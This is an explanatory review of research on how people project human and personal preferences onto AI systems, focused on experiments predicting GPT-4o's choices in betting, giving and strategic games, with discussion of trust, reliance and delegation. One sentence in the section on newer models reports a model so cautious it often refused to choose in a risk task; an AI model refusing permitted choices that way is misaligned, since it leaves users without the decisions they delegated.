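# Anthropomorphic projection onto AI systems and its effects on trust, delegation and welfare

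## What it means to project human traits onto an AI

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, such as feelings, intentions or a personality, to something that is not human. People do it to pets, cars and gods. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that AI systems differ in one practical way, because people also act on the suggestions and decisions these systems produce. A wrong idea of what an AI is like can therefore lead to a wrong decision.

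A donor who receives an appeal from a charity could spend an evening reading its accounts and looking into its record, or she could let an AI agent (a program that takes actions for its user, such as making payments) decide how much to give. On her own, she would give about a quarter of the money she has put aside. She assumes the agent will be about as generous as she is and lets it decide, and it gives away half. The agent has not malfunctioned, and half is a respectable amount to give, but it is not what she wanted. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) uses a donor in this position to illustrate its theory of delegation. The figures here are close to those from the paper's laboratory experiment, where people gave away 27 of 100 tokens on average and expected OpenAI's GPT-4o to give 32, but it gave 49.

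### Four kinds of projection

Several different assumptions could have led the donor to her mistake. She may have thought that an AI chooses much as people in general do. This is anthropomorphic projection: expecting an AI's choices to be closer to the average human choice than they are. Or she may have thought that it chooses as she herself does, which is self-projection: expecting an AI's choices to resemble one's own more than they do. (Between humans, psychologists call a similar habit the false consensus effect.)

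For a person of average generosity, anthropomorphic projection and self-projection lead to the same prediction. For people who are more or less generous than average, the predictions differ. Suppose that people give 27 tokens on average and that an AI gives 49 whoever the user is. One user would give 7 tokens and another 47. If both expect the AI to give 32, they show only anthropomorphic projection, because their guess is close to the human average and doesn't depend on their own generosity. If the less generous user expects 39 and the more generous one expects 59, their average guess is correct, and all of the error is self-projection. Guesses of 22 and 42 would show both kinds of projection. Researchers can therefore detect anthropomorphic projection from the average prediction, but to detect self-projection they need to compare each person's prediction with that person's own choice.

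Both of these concern preferences. A person may also misjudge what an AI is able to do. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) study people's tendency to expect an AI to succeed and fail where humans do. They call this "Human Projection", though difficulty projection is a more specific name. They give the example of ChatGPT, which passed a business-school course yet miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", a combination hardly any human would produce. Someone who sees only the miscount, and reasons as they would about a person, will conclude that the system is no good at anything harder. In the same way, the donor might watch her agent bungle a simple sum and decide that it could not read a balance sheet.

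Another form of projection is attributing a mind to the system, which is what most people mean by anthropomorphism. Freire and colleagues divide the mental capacities that people attribute into agency (planning, self-control, communication, moral action) and experience (feeling, pain, pleasure, consciousness). Someone can attribute agency to a system without attributing experience to it. The donor could believe that her agent weighed the charity's merits carefully without supposing that it felt sorry for anybody. Fluent language makes the impression of a mind hard to dismiss, and Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for this, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They think the impression may persist even when people know they are talking to a program.

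Researchers can check some of these assumptions more easily than others. They can compare what people expect of an AI's choices or test scores with its actual choices and scores, and measure the error. They have no known correct answers to compare against for feelings and consciousness, so researchers who study mind attribution can usually report how much mind people see in a chatbot but not how much those people overestimate it. A person can also make one of the four assumptions without making the others. For example, a user who is sure that a chatbot has no inner life may still expect it to give exactly what she would give.

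### From attribution to welfare

The concern about projection is a claim about a chain of effects. Attributing a human trait to an AI changes how capable people think it is or how well they think it matches their wishes. That belief changes how much they trust it and therefore what they let it do, which leaves them better or worse off.

| Link | The donor's case | What a researcher can record |
|---|---|---|
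| Attribution | She assumes that the agent is generous in the way people are | Ratings of human-likeness or mind |
| Perceived alignment or competence | She expects it to give about a quarter | Predictions of its choices or its test results |
| Trust | She feels comfortable leaving the matter to it | Questionnaire ratings |
| Reliance or delegation | She lets it pay | Advice followed, decisions handed over |
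| Welfare | She has lost more money than she wished and saved an evening | Outcomes valued by her own preferences, less her effort |

The difference between trust and reliance matters when interpreting the evidence. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe trust as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good things from another's actions. Reliance is a behavior. It doesn't rise in proportion to trust, since people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. This is over-reliance, which means acting on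 an AI's output when it is wrong, but we can't tell from the brief alone whether the lawyers trusted the model or were in a hurry.

Delegating a decision to an AI differs from asking for its advice. A donor who asks a chatbot how much to give, and reads "half", can still give a quarter. A donor who delegates learns the amount afterwards, if at all, so she must rely on her expectations of the AI before she has any output to check. Ibrahim and colleagues count ill-judged delegation as a form of overreliance, alongside accepting wrong output, but the two deserve separate treatment because much more is known about advice. According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of which tasks people would give to AI agents, most earlier research on trust and reliance studied AI that assisted human decision makers on tasks the researchers had picked. How well those results apply to agents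 is uncertain. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites evidence in its literature review that subjective trust is a main driver of delegation, and also evidence that reported trust and actual reliance can diverge. Both may be true, for different tasks or different people, but it would be rash to infer how much people delegate from a trust questionnaire.

A study usually measures only one or two of the links. He and colleagues measured what people expect an AI to choose, but they derived the consequences for delegation and welfare from a mathematical model, and none of their participants delegated anything. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) comes close to the donor's situation. Its participants considered a case in which somebody had delegated a task to a language model, and the model received £10 and could pass any part of it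 to another participant. But the experiment elicited norms, and people can agree on which divisions are proper and still be wrong about how a model would actually divide the money.

A preference for an AI's advice does not show that the advice will change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided on a donation, discussed it with a human or an AI adviser, and then made a final decision. The AI advisers wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the humans. They named a specific amount in 64% of conversations, while humans did so in 33%, and 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was doing, compared with 47% of the human advisers. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of adviser changed how much people gave.

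Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that robot researchers often use one word for both the human-like features that a designer builds in and the human qualities that an observer reads into the machine. The features can fail to prompt the attribution, and people also attribute intentions to machines with no human-like features. An experimenter who gives a chatbot a name and a face has changed its design. If trust then rises, attribution is a likely reason, but researchers have to measure attribution to find out.

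Welfare here means how well off people end up by their own preferences, net of effort. The donor whose agent gave too much is not necessarily worse off, because delegating saved her an evening of work. People over-delegate only when they hand over a decision they would have kept if they had correct beliefs about the AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* also raises the possibility that delegation takes away some of the value people get from an activity, even when the agent completes it successfully. Some donors like choosing their charities, so they may lose some of that value even if the agent gives the right amount.

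### Trust that is too high, and trust that is too low

People can trust an AI too much or too little. A person who overestimates how much a chatbot understands may rely on it for legal or mental-health advice, while a sceptic may refuse to trust a triage system that would speed up care in a crowded emergency room. Both examples come from In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*. Automation researchers have long called relying too much "misuse" and relying too little "disuse". Dreyfuss and Raux found that difficulty projection can lead people to adopt an AI too widely or to reject a good one, depending on which of its successes and failures they see.

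Over-trust is trust beyond what an AI's performance or alignment warrants, so establishing it requires measuring both users' trust and the AI's performance or alignment. A high trust rating alone is not evidence of over-trust. If users rate two chatbots at 6 out of 7 for trustworthiness, but one answers 95% of their questions correctly and the other 60%, only the second gives cause for concern. Likewise, if a friendly name raises average trust from 4 to 5, researchers need the chatbot's record to tell whether the increase is harmful or corrects the judgement of users who had been underrating a good system.

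Counting how often people follow an AI's advice has the same weakness. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. One user accepts the 80 right ones and rejects the rest. Another accepts 80 without distinguishing right from wrong, so 64 of them are right and 16 are wrong. Their acceptance rates are equal, but the second user has over-relied 16 times and under-relied 16 times by rejecting good recommendations. Raees and Papangelis use "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Researchers can measure it only by scoring each decision against the right answer. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments on AI-assisted decisions that did this, and kept 22 papers from 729 search results. The papers they discarded included several that had recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switches to its answer.

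The donor's case is even harder because there is no right answer to score against. A study has to compare the AI's choice with what she would have chosen with the facts in front of her, so it must collect both. Ibrahim and colleagues expect overreliance to be harder to detect and potentially more consequential in such matters, which include life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements.

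### Two older accounts

In the 1990s, well before chatbots became fluent, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people apply social rules to computers automatically, a theory known as "computers are social actors" (CASA). According to Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, their explanation was evolutionary. For nearly all of human history only living creatures behaved socially, so the brain reacts to a social cue from a machine as it would to one from a person. Reeves and Nass did not regard this as anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious belief, because users treated computers as human while knowing that computers did not warrant it.

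*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports an experiment in which 56 students ranked twelve items by their importance for surviving in a desert, then compared their rankings with a computer's. The computer generated its ranking from each student's own by a fixed rule, so that it differed from everyone's to the same degree. Students who were told that they and the computer would receive a single joint evaluation judged it more similar to themselves than other students did, although its actual similarity was the same. They also moved their final rankings further towards the computer's. Telling students that they were on the "blue team" with a "blue computer" had no effect. The experiment did not measure whether the students' rankings improved, so it is evidence that the computer influenced them, not that they relied on it too much.

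The claim that such responses are universal has held up less well. In the original politeness study, which had ten people per condition, participants rated a computer tutor 5.6 on a ten-point index when they answered on that computer, and 4.5 when they answered on an identical one next door. Heyselaar repeated the procedure with 132 people and got 5.7 in both conditions. She argues that the effect occurs with novel technology and fades with familiarity, but concedes that participants today may assume all computers share data, and so may have been polite to both. She did not test chatbots or any social response other than politeness.

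*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three factors to explain why the same person anthropomorphises at some times and not at others. Sociality motivation is the desire for social contact, which makes people who lack human company more inclined to see human qualities elsewhere. Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict what another agent will do, which grows when the agent is unfamiliar or erratic. Elicited agent knowledge is what a person already knows about humans and can readily apply to the thing in question. People draw most readily on their knowledge of themselves.

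## Predicting what an AI would choose on a person's behalf

If people predict an unfamiliar agent's behaviour from what they know about themselves and other humans, their predictions of an AI's choices should lean towards human choices. He and colleagues tested this in an incentivised experiment, in which participants' pay depends on their choices or on the accuracy of their predictions. In January 2025 they recruited 300 US residents through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. Participants first made nine decisions for themselves, then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose for a human user in the same nine situations and in a tenth they had not faced.

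The session took about 13 minutes and paid $4.15 on average, of which $2.70 was a fixed fee. Participants earned the rest in tokens worth a tenth of a cent each, and a prediction within 10% of the AI's average choice earned 100 tokens, or ten cents. They learned their results only at the end, so they could not use feedback on early predictions to improve later ones.

The researchers published their plan, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025), before collecting any data. It committed them to 300 participants, to OpenAI's GPT-4o as the AI whose choices would count as correct, and to the two main calculations described below. Without these commitments, they could have picked whichever comparison looked best across ten tasks and several AI models.

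### The ten decisions

Two of the decisions involved risk. In one, participants had 100 tokens and chose how many to bet. They had a 35% chance of getting back three times their stake and otherwise lost it. In the other, they had 200 tokens and a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times their stake. A stake of 100 tokens returns 105 on average in the first bet and 125 in the second, so someone who cared only about the average return would bet everything both times.

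In a third decision, participants stated how many tokens in 60 days, from 150 to 400, would be as good to them as 150 tokens in 30 days. The computer then drew a number from the same range. If the draw was higher than a participant's answer, she received the drawn number of tokens after 60 days, and if it was lower, she received 150 after 30 days. Participants gained nothing by exaggerating, because their answers determined only which option they received, not how much the later option paid.

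Four of the decisions were dictator games, in which participants chose how many tokens to give to a randomly selected stranger, who had no say. They had 100 tokens in one game and 300 in another. In the other two they had 100 tokens, but each token they gave became two tokens for the stranger in one game and half a token in the other. The tenth situation, for which participants only made a prediction, was a gift out of 200 tokens.

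The outcomes of the last two decisions depended on what other people did. One was a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earned 80 tokens each and two defectors 70 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 90 and the cooperator 60. Each player earns ten tokens more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers labelled the options A and B so that the words would not sway anybody. The other decision was a guessing game in which everyone in a session of 100 people picked a whole number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average won 5,000 tokens. A player who expects the others to average 50 should pick about 33, but should go lower if the others reason the same way, and so on towards zero.

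Eight of the ten problems came from an earlier study by the economists Snowberg and Yariv, and this group's choices were mostly similar to those in that study. For example, participants gave 27 tokens out of 100, compared with 26 among Snowberg and Yariv's online participants. The newer group was more cautious with the first bet, however (32 tokens compared with 44).

### Measuring GPT-4o's choices

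GPT-4o received the same short instructions before every question. They described it as a powerful decision-making agent and a helpful assistant, and stated that the user was busy, wanted an answer in a fixed format and might earn tokens depending on that answer. Participants read these instructions before making their predictions. The instructions did not describe the user's tastes, so GPT-4o could not adapt its choices to a particular person. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, also notes that nobody had personalised the AI to the participants.

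Each question to GPT-4o ended with an instruction to answer with only a number, or with A or B in the prisoner's dilemma. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece. He and colleagues recorded the 20 most probable first pieces and averaged the numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If a model put 90% on "50" and 10% on "40", its average choice would be 49. The probabilities vary slightly from run to run, so the researchers repeated the procedure 100 times and averaged the results. The top 20 pieces accounted for 99.6% of the total probability.

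The result is a precise estimate of what GPT-4o would answer immediately. The format did not let it work through the problem in writing first, as an agent handling somebody's money normally would, and doing so might have changed its choices.

### Predictions close to the human average

The table gives the averages for each task, along with two measures explained below it.

| Decision | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | Relative prediction accuracy | Self-projection slope |
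|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens (35% chance) | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Bet from 200 tokens (50% chance) | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Tokens required for waiting 30 more days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Gift from 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gift from 300 tokens | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Gift from 100, doubled for the recipient | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
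| Gift from 100, halved for the recipient | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Number in the guessing game | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Gift from 200 tokens | not asked | 62.3 | 95.8 | | |

Relative prediction accuracy compares two distances: how far the average prediction lies from the AI's average choice, and how far it lies from the average human choice. If P is the average prediction, Y the AI's average choice and X the average human choice, then

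relative prediction accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|).

Relative prediction accuracy is 0 when people predict exactly the human average, 1 when they predict the AI's choice correctly, and 0.5 when their prediction is equally far from both. When choosing how much of 100 tokens to give away, people gave 27.27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 31.68, but it gave 48.94. Their prediction was 4.41 tokens from the human average and 17.26 from GPT-4o's choice. Dividing 4.41 by the sum of these distances, 21.67, gives a relative prediction accuracy of about 0.20. Participants realised that the AI would be more generous than people, but their prediction covered only about a fifth of the gap.

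That was their best result. The measure ranges from 0.08 to 0.20 across the nine tasks, so in every task the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection. Sampling error is unlikely to explain it, since all the 95% confidence intervals lie below 0.5. The widest interval, which reaches 0.45, is for the gift that halved in value. People and GPT-4o were only 11 tokens apart on that task, so chance differences between participants had a larger effect on the measure. The researchers had planned to drop any task in which the human and AI averages differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation of people's choices, but none did.

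The formula uses only the sizes of the distances, so a prediction that moves from the human average towards the AI's choice can get the same score as one that moves away from it. In the 100-token bet, people bet 32 tokens and GPT-4o bet 12, yet participants predicted that it would bet 36. They expected the AI to be bolder than people, when it was far more cautious. The score of 0.15 suggests a small move towards the AI's choice, but a score that accounted for direction would be about −0.22. In the other eight tasks, the average prediction lay between the human and AI averages.

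Participants also underestimated how much GPT-4o's choices would change with the terms of a decision. As a gift's value to the recipient rose from half a token to one to two, GPT-4o raised its gift from 39 to 49 to 64. People gave 27 to 29 in all three cases and predicted that the AI would give 30 to 33. GPT-4o's stakes also differed more between the two bets than participants expected. It staked 12% of its tokens on the worse bet and 62% on the better one, while they expected 36% and 48%. A rule of thumb such as "the AI is more cautious than I am" would not have corrected both predictions, because it held for only one of the bets.

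Some participants may have asked a chatbot for help. The researchers recorded who copied text from the page, and 11% had done so at least once. Excluding these people lowers relative prediction accuracy a little further, to between 0.05 and 0.17. Participants in a follow-up came considerably closer when predicting other people, so the tasks were not impossible to predict.

Predicting what an AI will give is different from judging what it ought to give. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, British participants judged offers from a language model less appropriate than the same offers from a person, although the most common response was the same for both.

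People do not always expect an AI to behave like an ordinary person. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-player version of the guessing game in April 2024, against other students and then against ChatGPT and Claude. On average the students chose 29 against people and 23 against the AI models. Those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to be cooperative. Both models chose 50. Participants in a later experiment by He and colleagues made the opposite mistake, predicting 49 when GPT-4o chose 24. The studies are hard to compare directly because the students were trying to win, came mainly from quantitative subjects, and played against older models.

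### Predictions that follow a person's own choices

To measure self-projection, He and colleagues fitted a straight line for each task, relating each participant's prediction to that participant's own choice:

prediction = constant + slope × own choice.

GPT-4o's average choice is the same for every participant, so if they had all known it, they would have made the same prediction and the slope would have been zero. With a slope of 1, two people whose own choices differ by 50 tokens will on average make predictions that also differ by 50. With a slope of 0.4, their predictions will differ by 20 on average.

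The slopes range from 0.15 to 0.49, and all nine are clearly different from zero. People who took more risks expected the AI to take more risks, and generous people expected more generosity. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the slope is smallest, cooperators put the AI's cooperation rate about 15 percentage points higher than defectors did. A yes-or-no choice is a crude measure of how cooperative somebody is, which may partly explain the low slope.

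For the gift from 100 tokens, the fitted line implies that a person who gave nothing would predict a gift of about 22, and a person who gave half would predict about 40. GPT-4o gave 49, so both predictions are too low. The second is closer only because that person's own choice happened to resemble GPT-4o's, and even that person underestimated the similarity. A positive slope therefore means that participants' predictions depended on their own preferences when the correct answer did not. It doesn't mean that every participant overestimated how similar GPT-4o was to them.

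Differences in participants' own choices account for between 8% and 25% of the variation in their predictions, depending on the task, so most of the disagreement about what the AI would choose has some other source.

Participants might have remembered their answers from the first part and typed them in again. To test this, they were asked to predict how much the AI would give from 200 tokens, a choice none of them had made. A participant who had given 50 tokens more than another out of 100 predicted, on average, that the AI would give about 42 tokens more out of 200. As a share of the total, this is much the same slope as before. Choices in the 100-token giving task account for 18% of the variation in these predictions, compared with 4% for one of the bets and less than 1% for the other. According to He and colleagues, this suggests that people project a particular trait, in this case their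 generosity, and don't merely repeat a number. The test rules out literal repetition, but a participant who remembered giving 30 out of 100 could still have doubled it.

The true slopes may be somewhat steeper. People sometimes choose carelessly, so a single choice is a noisy measure of what they prefer, and this noise flattens the fitted line. He and colleagues corrected for it in the six tasks that closely resembled others (the two bets and the four gifts) by using each person's choices in the related tasks as a second measure of the same preference. This raised the slopes for those tasks from 0.35–0.49 to 0.41–0.55. Removing the participants who had copied text barely changed the original slopes.

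### Why people are not just averaging themselves with the AI

A simpler explanation, without two kinds of projection, might seem to cover both findings. People may have a fair idea of what the AI would choose, then shift their prediction towards what they would choose themselves. Each prediction would then be a weighted average of the person's own choice and the AI's true choice.

If this explanation is right, the slope and the relative prediction accuracy should always add up to 1. For example, if people put a weight of 35% on their own choice and the remaining 65% on the AI's true choice, the slope should be 0.35 and the accuracy 0.65. In the 100-token giving task, the slope was about 0.35, so the average prediction should have been about 41 tokens (35% of people's own average of 27 plus 65% of the AI's average of 49), but it was 32. An average prediction of 32 would require a weight of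 about 80% on people's own choices, and the slope would then have been about 0.80.

The result is the same in every task. The two measures add up to between 0.28 and 0.60, and every 95% confidence interval for the sum is below 1. The intervals remain below 1 after the correction for noisy choices, though only narrowly for the gift that halved in value, where the upper bound is 0.98.

He and colleagues therefore use a formula with a third ingredient, the average human choice:

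prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × human average + r × (AI's choice − human average).

Here ρ is the self-projection slope, and r is the share of the gap between humans and the AI that people anticipate, as estimated by relative prediction accuracy. Someone with correct beliefs would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. For the participant who gave 50 tokens out of 100, the formula attributes about 17 tokens of her prediction of 40 to her own choice, 18 to the human average and 4 to the difference she correctly expects between the AI and humans. Participants seem to have started from a mix of their own choice and what people in general would choose, then adjusted a little because the chooser was an AI. The estimate of r is meaningful only if predictions move in the right direction, and in the 100-token bet they did not.

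### Which AI did participants have in mind?

He and colleagues scored every prediction against GPT-4o, but participants knew only that they were predicting "an AI chatbot" and may have had a different one in mind. The researchers put the same questions to three other models of the time, OpenAI's smaller GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro and Gemini-1.5-Flash. The models disagreed with one another far more than one might expect.

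| Decision | People predicted | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-1.5-Pro | Gemini-1.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens | 36 | 12 | 21 | 100 | 32 |
| Tokens required for waiting | 282 | 175 | 224 | 150 | 165 |
| Gift from 100 tokens | 32 | 49 | 31 | 89 | 0 |
| Gift from 100, doubled | 33 | 64 | 23 | 100 | 87 |
| Cooperation | 51% | 10% | 93% | 0% | 50% |
| Guessing game | 49 | 24 | 34 | 22 | 33 |

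If the researchers had chosen GPT-4o-mini as the benchmark, participants' prediction for the 100-token gift would have been almost perfect, with a relative prediction accuracy of 0.94. Their prediction of cooperation fits Gemini-1.5-Flash nearly as well (0.88). Across the three extra models and nine tasks, 5 of the 27 scores are above 0.5. One of the five is uninformative, because GPT-4o-mini and the human participants chose almost the same amount and the planned exclusion rule would have removed the task. In the other four, the model's choice happened to be near the human average. So the predictions were accurate when the AI behaved like a person, as one would expect if participants were predicting a person's choices.

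A participant who did not know which chatbot to expect could have hedged by guessing somewhere in the middle. Hedging could reasonably explain the predictions for the 100-token bet, where the four models average 41 and participants said 36, but not for the doubled gift, where the models average 68 and participants said 33. In two other tasks the choice of model hardly matters, because all four models required far fewer tokens for waiting, and chose much lower numbers in the guessing game, than participants predicted. The evidence of anthropomorphic projection is strongest in those two tasks and weaker where the models disagree.

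### What newer models change

Everyone in the experiment was predicting the choices of a model that newer ones have long since surpassed. He and his colleagues acknowledge that newer models might come closer to what people expect, and they hope others will measure this. Nobody appears to have repeated the prediction tasks with a newer model, but there is evidence on how models' choices have changed.

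GPT models' attitude to risk has changed considerably. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered AI models a choice between a sure sum and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and varied the sum to find the point at which a model was indifferent. For GPT-4.1 this was 7.6 tokens, well below the gamble's average value of 10, which indicates caution. It was 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as perfect neutrality towards risk. A model that behaved this way in He and colleagues' experiment would stake all its tokens on both bets. People's prediction of 36 out of 100 would then be too low, whereas for GPT-4o it was too high. Other recent models have become more cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues found Claude Opus 5 more cautious than its competitors, and Claude Opus 5.5 so cautious that it often refused to choose.

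GPT-4o's generosity looks more typical. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from eight companies on the giving task, and most of them tended to split the money equally. Humans give away about 28% on average, according to an earlier review that the paper cites. Short, neutral instructions placed before the question had little effect, but several models became markedly more generous when given the longer standing instructions that DeepSeek had written for its own chatbot. One Gemini model gave away far more when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin". GPT-4o's 49 tokens are therefore its choice under one particular set of instructions. Participants had read those instructions, so the comparison was fair to them, but a user who writes different ones may get an agent that chooses differently.

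The self-projection slopes are less exposed to this problem because they are calculated only from people's predictions and their own choices. Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model would immediately change relative prediction accuracy, but the slopes would change only if people began to think about AI differently. He and colleagues therefore expect self-projection to outlast the present models, as long as people with different preferences are predicting the same response. If an agent knew its user, however, its choices would vary with hers, and some positive slope would be correct.

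Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to build agents that choose on a person's behalf. Their 267 American participants made 13 choices between lotteries and wrote instructions explaining how they liked to choose. Each participant had two agents, one that saw only their choices and one that saw only their instructions. In 13 new problems, the agent that saw the choices matched 74% of the participant's own decisions, and the agent that saw the instructions matched 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the participant would have matched 65%.

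Unlike the participants in He and colleagues' experiment, these people did delegate. Each picked one of the two agents, and its choices could determine their bonus. They also knew which model they were dealing with. Most (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. Among those for whom one agent was better, only 56% picked it, a rate Ellis and Huang could not distinguish from chance. This error differs from projection because it concerns which of two personalised agents knows a person better. It suggests that people find it hard to judge how well an AI matches their preferences, even when the model is recent and they have told it what they want. However, participants had to choose one of the agents, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done better to decide for themselves.

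## Why people see their own preferences in an AI, and whether that is a mistake

The self-projection slopes measure how closely people's predictions follow their own choices, but not why. He and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. People may think that companies design AI models to behave like humans, and economists have often found that people project their own tastes and knowledge onto other humans. Or they may find an AI hard to predict, especially if they have rarely used one, and use a simple default such as what they would do themselves.

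Anchoring may also explain the effect. Everyone in the experiment chose first and predicted afterwards, so participants may have started their predictions from the answer they had just given. In that case, the experiment would have created the effect, and it might not occur in a donor who had never considered how much to give. If inexperience is the cause instead, the effect should fade as people use AI more.

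### Repeating an answer or projecting a taste

Participants never chose a gift from 200 tokens themselves, so their predictions for that task can't be literal repetitions of an earlier choice. If they were anchoring on remembered numbers in the other tasks, their prediction for each task should follow their choice in that task more closely than their choices in similar ones. But participants' own gifts from 100 tokens account for 12% of the variation in predictions for that task, while their gifts from 300 tokens account for 14%. For predictions about the gift that halved in value, the choice in the same task and the choices in the two plain giving tasks each account for about 16% of the variation.

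The results for the doubled gift and the two bets fit anchoring better. A participant's own doubled gift accounts for 25% of the variation in predictions for that task, and no other gift accounts for more than 14%. For the larger bet, a participant's own choice in that bet accounts for 25% of the variation in predictions, and their choice in the other bet accounts for 13%. These results may partly reflect anchoring, but people may also have views about doubled gifts in particular and project those onto the AI.

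He and colleagues' correction for noisy answers, though introduced for a different purpose, also helps to distinguish projection from anchoring. Suppose a participant means to bet 30 tokens and carelessly enters 40. If she anchors on her answer, the extra ten tokens will influence her prediction as much as the other 30 do. If she projects her attitude to risk, the slip will not affect her prediction, and such slips will make the measured slope too flat. Correcting for them should therefore raise the slope if people project a taste, and leave it unchanged if they anchor. The slope rose in all six tasks where the researchers could apply the correction, for example from 0.37 to 0.49 in the first bet. Each increase is modest compared with its margin of error, but all six favour projection over anchoring.

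### Experience and time to think

At the end of the session, participants reported how often they used generative AI, which models they had tried and whether they paid for one. On average, they used it two days a week. The typical projection slope was about 0.4. It was 0.06 lower among people who used AI at least two days a week than among the rest (95% confidence interval from 0.16 lower to 0.05 higher). Paying subscribers projected as much as everyone else. People who had used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek projected slightly more than people who had not, by 0.08.

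Experience did not make predictions more accurate either. On a 100-point scale, participants typically missed GPT-4o's choices by about 30 points, and heavy use changed this by roughly a tenth of a point. This is evidence against inexperience as the main cause, but it covers only the kind of experience participants had. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails never sees how it divides money with a stranger. He and colleagues did not test what happens when people watch an AI make such choices and learn the results.

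Thinking for longer may help a little. When participants took more than the median time over a prediction, the slope was 0.055 lower, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers compared each prediction with the participant's own usual pace, the difference was 0.048 and no longer significant. Nobody told participants to slow down, so those who took longer may have differed in other ways. Even if the extra time caused the whole difference, it would reduce a slope of 0.40 only to about 0.35.

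### Predicting people instead of an AI

If people rely on their own preferences because an AI is hard to predict, they should rely on them less when predicting other humans, whom they know better. In September 2025, He and colleagues recruited 300 new participants, who made the same nine choices and then predicted the average choices of the other participants. The table compares their results with those of the original experiment. The error is the distance between the average prediction and the average choice, in tokens unless marked otherwise.

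| Decision | Slope, predicting AI | Slope, predicting people | Error, predicting AI | Error, predicting people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens | 0.37 | 0.33 | 24.7 | 2.1 |
| Bet from 200 tokens | 0.44 | 0.36 | 26.3 | 1.1 |
| Tokens required for waiting | 0.46 | 0.57 | 107.4 | 5.8 |
| Gift from 100 tokens | 0.35 | 0.55 | 17.3 | 3.8 |
| Gift from 300 tokens | 0.44 | 0.58 | 52.2 | 8.8 |
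| Gift from 100, doubled | 0.49 | 0.47 | 31.4 | 3.9 |
| Gift from 100, halved | 0.38 | 0.59 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| Cooperation | 0.15 | 0.22 | 41 points | 1 point |
| Guessing game | 0.40 | 0.44 | 24.4 | 0.8 |

People projected onto other humans about as much as onto an AI. On average, the slope relating participants' own choices to their predictions was 0.87 times as steep for the AI as for humans, though it was steeper for the AI in both bets and, very slightly, for the doubled gift. So people did not rely more on themselves when the target was unfamiliar, but their predictions were more scattered. Participants' own choices accounted for 8% to 25% of the variation in predictions about the AI, compared with 21% to 43% for predictions about people.

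The errors in the average predictions were nearly three times as large for the AI as for humans in the halved gift, and the ratio was higher in every other task. Yet the two groups' predictions were often almost the same. Both expected an average of 49 in the guessing game, and for the first bet, one group expected the AI to stake 36 tokens while the other expected people to stake 33. The predictions were about right for humans and badly wrong for GPT-4o. This is the best evidence in the experiments that people predict an AI by thinking about what a human would do.

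The researchers ran the two experiments eight months apart with different people, which weakens the comparison. The second group was older (44 on average, compared with 37) and less generous, giving 20 tokens out of 100 where the first group had given 27. These differences could easily shift a slope slightly, so the ratio of 0.87 is only approximate, but they are much too small to explain the gap in accuracy.

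It is less clear that people project because they believe an AI is like a human. He and colleagues asked participants whether AI decisions are on average similar to human ones. Those who agreed had a slope only 0.03 steeper than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their predictions of GPT-4o's choices were about 8% more accurate. People may use humans as a model for an AI without definitely believing that the two are alike.

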